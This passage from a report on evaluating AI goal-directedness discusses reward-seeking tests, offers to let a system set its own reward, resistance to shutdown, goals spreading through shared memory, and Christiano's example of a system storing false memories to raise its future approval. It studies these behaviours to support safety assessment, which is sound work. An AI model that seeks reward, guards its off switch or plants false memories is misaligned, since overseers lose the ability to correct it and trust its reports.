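*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, states that its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another aim. The results therefore don't show the model's horizon, because an on-episode seeker and a beyond-episode seeker would both break the promise if they expected the grader to reward doing so.

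A similar experiment could test horizon directly by changing what a model believes about later episodes. One copy might learn that a certain coding style raises the marks of later copies, and another that it lowers them. Both would learn that the style has no effect on their own mark. An on-episode seeker should use the style equally often in both cases, while a beyond-episode seeker should use it more when it expects later copies to benefit. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a model that reasons about its copies might treat the two cases differently for the same reasons that apply to the button.

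### Honest offers and changes during use

Developers can also test horizon with a real version of the button. They give a system control over its own weights and training inside an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what is happening, which Redwood Research calls an "honest test". If the system sets its reward to the maximum, they will probably not deploy it. An on-episode seeker should take the reward anyway, since it doesn't care about later deployment, while a system that wants to be deployed should refuse.

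A refusal is hard to interpret, because the system may not want reward or may not believe the offer. It might expect the developers to interrupt it and train it not to accept such offers again. The developers could build trust by keeping their promises, but if they train the system against the results of these tests, it may learn that the offers are traps.

A system's horizon can also grow after testing. A system whose only goal is its current reward has little reason to preserve that goal, while one with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to make its later behaviour serve it. If a system already gets nearly all the short-term reward it can, a slight preference about the long term may start to determine its choices.

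Such a change might need to happen only once. In Redwood Research's account, one copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it to others through shared memory or messages. Something similar happened when xAI's chatbot Grok went through a period of often calling itself "MechaHitler" on X. Without shared memory, such a goal could still spread through other channels or through further training on the system's output. Tests therefore need to cover systems that have been working for some time, with the notes and messages they have accumulated.

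## Judging whether a system has goals at all

The question of how far ahead a system's goals reach arises only if the system has goals. A system without goals has no instrumental drives, since a drive requires choosing actions for their outcomes. But an assessor can't establish that a system has goals just by finding one that fits its behaviour, because any behaviour fits some goal.

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) traces this objection to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was answering the argument, familiar from Omohundro, that a capable system will act as if it maximised a utility function. Given a complete record of what any system did, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other, and the system will have maximised it perfectly. By this standard, the door logger has the goal of writing its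 numbered lines, and a stone has the goal of lying in the road. Such a function also can't be used to predict what a system will do, because it is copied from the record of what the system did.

Attributing a goal to a system is useful when it lets us predict what the system will do in situations nobody has observed. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. If fetching coffee is its goal, we should expect it to resist being switched off, even if nobody has ever tried, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

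### Behaviour and internal structure

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we judge whether a system has goals only by whether assuming so helps us predict its behavior. As Shimi and colleagues explain, Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. We can simulate its physics, reason from what its parts are designed to do, or treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance, and thinks we are entitled to it whenever it gives better predictions or takes less effort, whatever happens inside the system. For example, nobody could work out a chess engine's next move from the voltages in its chips, but we can quickly predict that it will pick a move that helps it win, and we will usually be right.

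Richard Ngo, whose doubts about myopic training came up earlier, looks inside the system for six abilities:

- self-awareness, meaning that the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action
- consequentialism, or choosing among them by their outcomes
- scale, or giving weight to distant effects
- coherence, or working towards a single plan
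- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

Each of these properties comes in degrees. A chess engine plans and chooses moves by their outcomes, but it has no representation of itself and gives no weight to anything off the board, so its plans never take its own survival into account, however well it plays.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness by how separate the goal is from the rest of the system. A clean system has something like a slot for its goal and a general ability to pursue whatever goal is in it. In a messy system, the apparent goal emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. Carlsmith's example is a bond trader whose instincts work better than careful calculation in the bond market but would fail in cryptocurrency. People seem to be somewhere in between and still seek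 power, so a messy system isn't necessarily safe. Its drives are harder to predict, though, because it may resist being shut down in one setting and not in another.

An imaginary table listing a chess engine's move in every possible position shows the difference between judging by behaviour and judging by structure. The table would play exactly as the engine does, so anyone who judges only by ordinary games would have to reach the same conclusion about both. Anyone who looks inside would find that the engine searches for good outcomes, while the table only lists moves.

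Shah compares two noughts and crosses players: a program that searches using the current rules, and a table of moves made for the original rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. The table is therefore not goal-directed in the sense used here, because its choices stay the same when their consequences change.

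A table can still do harm, as the off-switch machine's two rows showed, but it can't produce a new way to protect the machine when someone installs a different switch. If a system lacks goals in this sense, the assessor can worry less about new drives, but still has to check for behaviour that training built in.

### Goals and reflexes as rival explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a recorded series of actions. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to actions. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal and a rate of mistakes. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

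P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)],

where each M is the probability that explanations of that kind, averaged together, gave to the observed actions.

The experiment used a marker moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 combinations and over 10¹⁴ possible tables of reactions. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The figures below are −ln M, so a lower number means a better explanation.

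| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the marker goes straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 means that an agent is over 900 times as likely as a device. Even the clumsy 66-step route is strong evidence of a goal, because simple reactions would hardly ever bring the marker to that balloon.

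The verdict depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the marker headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Modelling it as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this worse than modelling it as a device, with scores of 92.1 and 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, its score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. Limiting the list to four goals keeps the method from finding a goal in everything, but the method could easily misclassify a system that pursued a fifth goal as a device.

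This method would probably also classify the chess table as an agent. Orseau and colleagues say the same of AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong moves without any search. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a comparison is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

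In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and stepping left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this should step left. If instead the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, it should also step left, away from the cheese, in order to slide towards it. A mouse that makes both changes is choosing steps for where they lead.

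The same approach can distinguish means from ends. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adapts to the ice, it values being on a particular square for its own sake. An assessor could run a similar test with an off switch by truthfully telling a system that another machine will finish its work if it is shut down. If the system then stops guarding its switch, its drive to stay on was instrumental. If it keeps guarding the switch, it may value staying on as an end in itself.

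The system has to know about the change. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Oddly, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Language models are easier to test than most frozen policies, because they can read a description of the new consequences and may respond to it without retraining.

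### A test with two doors

Suppose a system has always found its reward behind the left of two doors. The assessor now moves the reward back and forth, tells the system each time where it is, and runs 50 trials with it on each side. The results for three imaginary systems might be:

| System | Goes left when told the reward is on the left | Goes left when told it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the reward | 48 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
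| Has a habit of going left | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Goes to whichever door the message names | 48 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

All three systems behave the same way before the swap. The swap identifies the system that acts from habit, but it doesn't distinguish the system that seeks the reward from the third, which has learned to go to whichever door the message names. The assessor can tell these two apart by rewording the message, for example to "the reward is no longer behind the right door". The system that seeks the reward then goes left, while the one that goes to the named door goes right. The assessor can also put the same reward behind both doors, since a system that seeks only the reward then has no reason to prefer either. The more varied the changes, the less plausible it is that a reflex covers them all.

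A system can fail this test and still have a goal. It may not have understood or believed the message, or it may want something other than the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that observers can learn only so much about a system's goals from its behaviour when its picture of the world is inaccurate. The paper also points out that a system with some other goal might do what the testers want because doing so serves that goal. To find such a goal, the assessor would have to vary the consequences of passing the test as well as what is behind the doors.

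### A graded measure

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for how well a goal predicts a system's choices compared with random guessing.

The calculation needs a prediction of how a system with a given goal behaves, and it shouldn't assume that the system is good at pursuing it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves that level, which adds as few other assumptions as possible. For a single choice, this policy picks each option with a probability proportional to

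exp(β × expected utility of the option).

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best option every time. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)],

where P(choice) is the probability that the policy gives to the system's actual choice, and n is the number of options. When there are several decisions, their terms are added up.

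Suppose the reward is behind each of the two doors equally often, and a system picks the door with the reward 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that door a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A system that always finds the reward scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system that always goes left scores 0, because knowing where the reward is doesn't help to predict its choice. These scores depend on the situations tested, because if the reward had always been on the left, the system that always goes left would also have scored 0.69.

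Rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and MEG is always zero for outcomes the system can't affect. A system that reliably picks the wrong door also scores 0.69, because being wrong every time takes as much precision as being right every time.

An assessor who doesn't know a system's goal can search a class of goals for the one with the highest score. The class has to exclude goals about the system's own actions. Otherwise Shah's problem returns, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The assessor has to choose outcomes in the world instead, and a low score may only mean that the relevant outcome wasn't among them.

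One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent heads for a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. As the goal widened from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. When the score was instead calculated for whichever goal best fit the agent's behaviour, it stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach those squares" described its behaviour better than the stated goal did.

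One of their theorems bears on drives. If a system can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier ones as towards the later one. For example, a system that steers what happens next week must also steer what happens tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's outcomes include everything through which it affects next week. An assessor can therefore look for signs of a long-range goal before the later outcome occurs. But a system can steer what happens tomorrow without having a goal for next week, so the theorem doesn't help to show that a goal is long-range.

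These calculations also require running different policies in the system's environment, and they may take too much computation for large problems. Nobody could yet run them on an office assistant with access to email. The two-door test is cruder but much easier to adapt.

### What measurements on language models found

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. Their score is

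GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A weak model that does its best therefore scores 1, and a strong one that doesn't bother scores less.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so measuring a block several times gave a better estimate of its height. In a separate task, the team asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. Suppose there are five blocks. Two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of about 17.5 cm. If a model's simulated towers average 17 cm but its actual towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

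The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by early 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task or on one that combined measuring with planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then built its towers from single measurements.

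The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

A low score here means a lack of effort towards the stated goal, but the model may still have other goals. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model pursuing those aims would take fewer measurements. Unstated goals matter more to someone worried about drives, and this test doesn't measure them.

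Arghal and colleagues looked more closely at one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through text mazes towards a goal square with the whole maze in view. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The swap resembles the two-door test, and a habit such as preferring to go right can't easily explain the result.

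In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The team then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The model was therefore pursuing the goal while also being drawn to something that usually helps. This is closer to Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than to a single clean goal. It also suggests that a system can keep collecting things that are usually useful even where they have no use, so showing that resources wouldn't help a system doesn't quite rule out that it will gather them.

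The team also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with that map, even where the map was slightly wrong. This helps distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that pursues a goal with a mistaken picture of the world. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes going further, using interventions to distinguish systems that store goals from systems that only appear to have them.

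The promise-breaking experiment with o3, described earlier, was effectively a two-door test. When the researchers changed what the model believed the grader rewarded, its behaviour changed too. Such results make it hard to maintain that language models never choose actions for their outcomes, though they don't show whether the goal belongs to the model or to a role it is playing.

### A predictor that writes a character's plans

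Suppose someone gives a consequence-blind predictor the opening of a story about a ship's computer that wants to stay switched on no matter what, and the predictor continues the story with a clever plan for locking the crew out of the control room. As with the thriller villain mentioned earlier, the goal belongs to the character, not the predictor.

The two-door test doesn't distinguish the predictor from the character. If the story puts a reward behind the right door, the character goes right, and if the reward is behind the left door, the character goes left, because those are the likely continuations. The predictor therefore passes the test just by predicting what the character would do. Telling the predictor about consequences outside the story doesn't help, because that is also text for it to continue.

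Changing the character is more revealing. A pure predictor should write a computer that wants to be switched off as readily as one that wants to stay on, and it should let a foolish character choose the wrong door. Suppose a model is given a large set of stories with the endings removed, and the computer resists shutdown in 30% of the original endings. A predictor should have the computer resist in about 30% of its own endings. If the model has it resist in 60%, including in stories where the computer has no reason to, the model may have a preference of its own. It may also be a poor predictor trained on too much fiction about rebellious computers, so the assessor should check whether it errs as much on other subjects.

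Shah at first thought that a system isn't goal-directed if it behaves that way only because it is looking at another agent. A commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" shouldn't count as a goal. Shah later accepted that it could, but still thought the distinction mattered.

Whether a drive belongs to the model or to a character it is playing matters because it determines how to remove the drive. If the model is playing a ship's computer that has a drive to stay on, a new prompt is enough to end that drive, although an agent product that feeds each output into the next call can keep the character going for days. Developers also train chat models to play one particular assistant in every conversation. If that assistant has a drive, every call starts with it, and changing the prompt may not be enough to remove it. In that case, it makes little practical difference whether we attribute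 the drive to the model or to the character.

### A goal that nobody built in

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, also described how one might acquire a long-term goal by accident. The toy system in *Optimization and goals* has two trained parts and a memory. At step t, one part chooses an action from the current memory, and the other updates the memory with a new observation:

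aₜ = A(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, xₜ)

Here s is the memory, x is the observation and a is the action. Overseers record how much they would approve of each possible action at each step, and training adjusts A and S to maximise the total approval over all steps.

A looks safe because it labels each memory with the action the overseers would approve of most and cannot take later steps into account. S is different because a memory is useful only later, so a good S keeps facts that future steps will need, stores the results of long calculations, and drops anything that someone will repeat anyway. Training therefore rewards S for taking long-term consequences into account, although the developers wanted a system that doesn't.

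During training, the observations come from a recording, so the memory can't affect what happens next. In use it can, because memories determine actions and actions change the world. Suppose S learns that the system remembers things better after writing them down. S could then store a false memory that the user asked for a note about some fact X, and A would write the note. If the unwanted note lowers approval by 1 point on each of two steps, and remembering X raises it by 0.5 on each of ten later steps, the net gain is 3 points. In Christiano's deliberately absurd extreme example, S stores a false request to build another AI that maximises the system's future approval.

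The training described so far does not reward this trick. With recorded observations, a false memory leads to worse actions and brings no later benefit. The goal emerges only if S has learned a general method of choosing the memory with the highest expected reward, and then applies it to a pattern it first encounters in use. Christiano expects powerful training to produce such a method, but fixed rules about what to remember might do equally well in training and would never try the trick. The construction shows that an unintended goal is possible, but not that it is likely. It becomes more likely if developers train the system while it acts in the world, because training then directly rewards a false memory that brings a later benefit. Liu and colleagues took a step in that direction with their note-keeping model, whose reward for a correct final answer also reinforced the notes that led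 to it.

One remedy is to train S only on how useful the memory is at the very next step, and hope that this also produces good long-term memories. Another is to have people approve each change to the memory, but they would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge.

A system that discards everything after each call has no S, so it can't acquire a drive this way. It loses that protection if a product lets the model write notes for later calls and developers train the model on how well those calls turn out. An assessor who tested only the actions of Christiano's system would find that it followed the user's wishes as recorded in its memory. A drive would show up in the memory itself, and the assessor can look for one by comparing the notes with the original conversations and checking for requests that nobody made.
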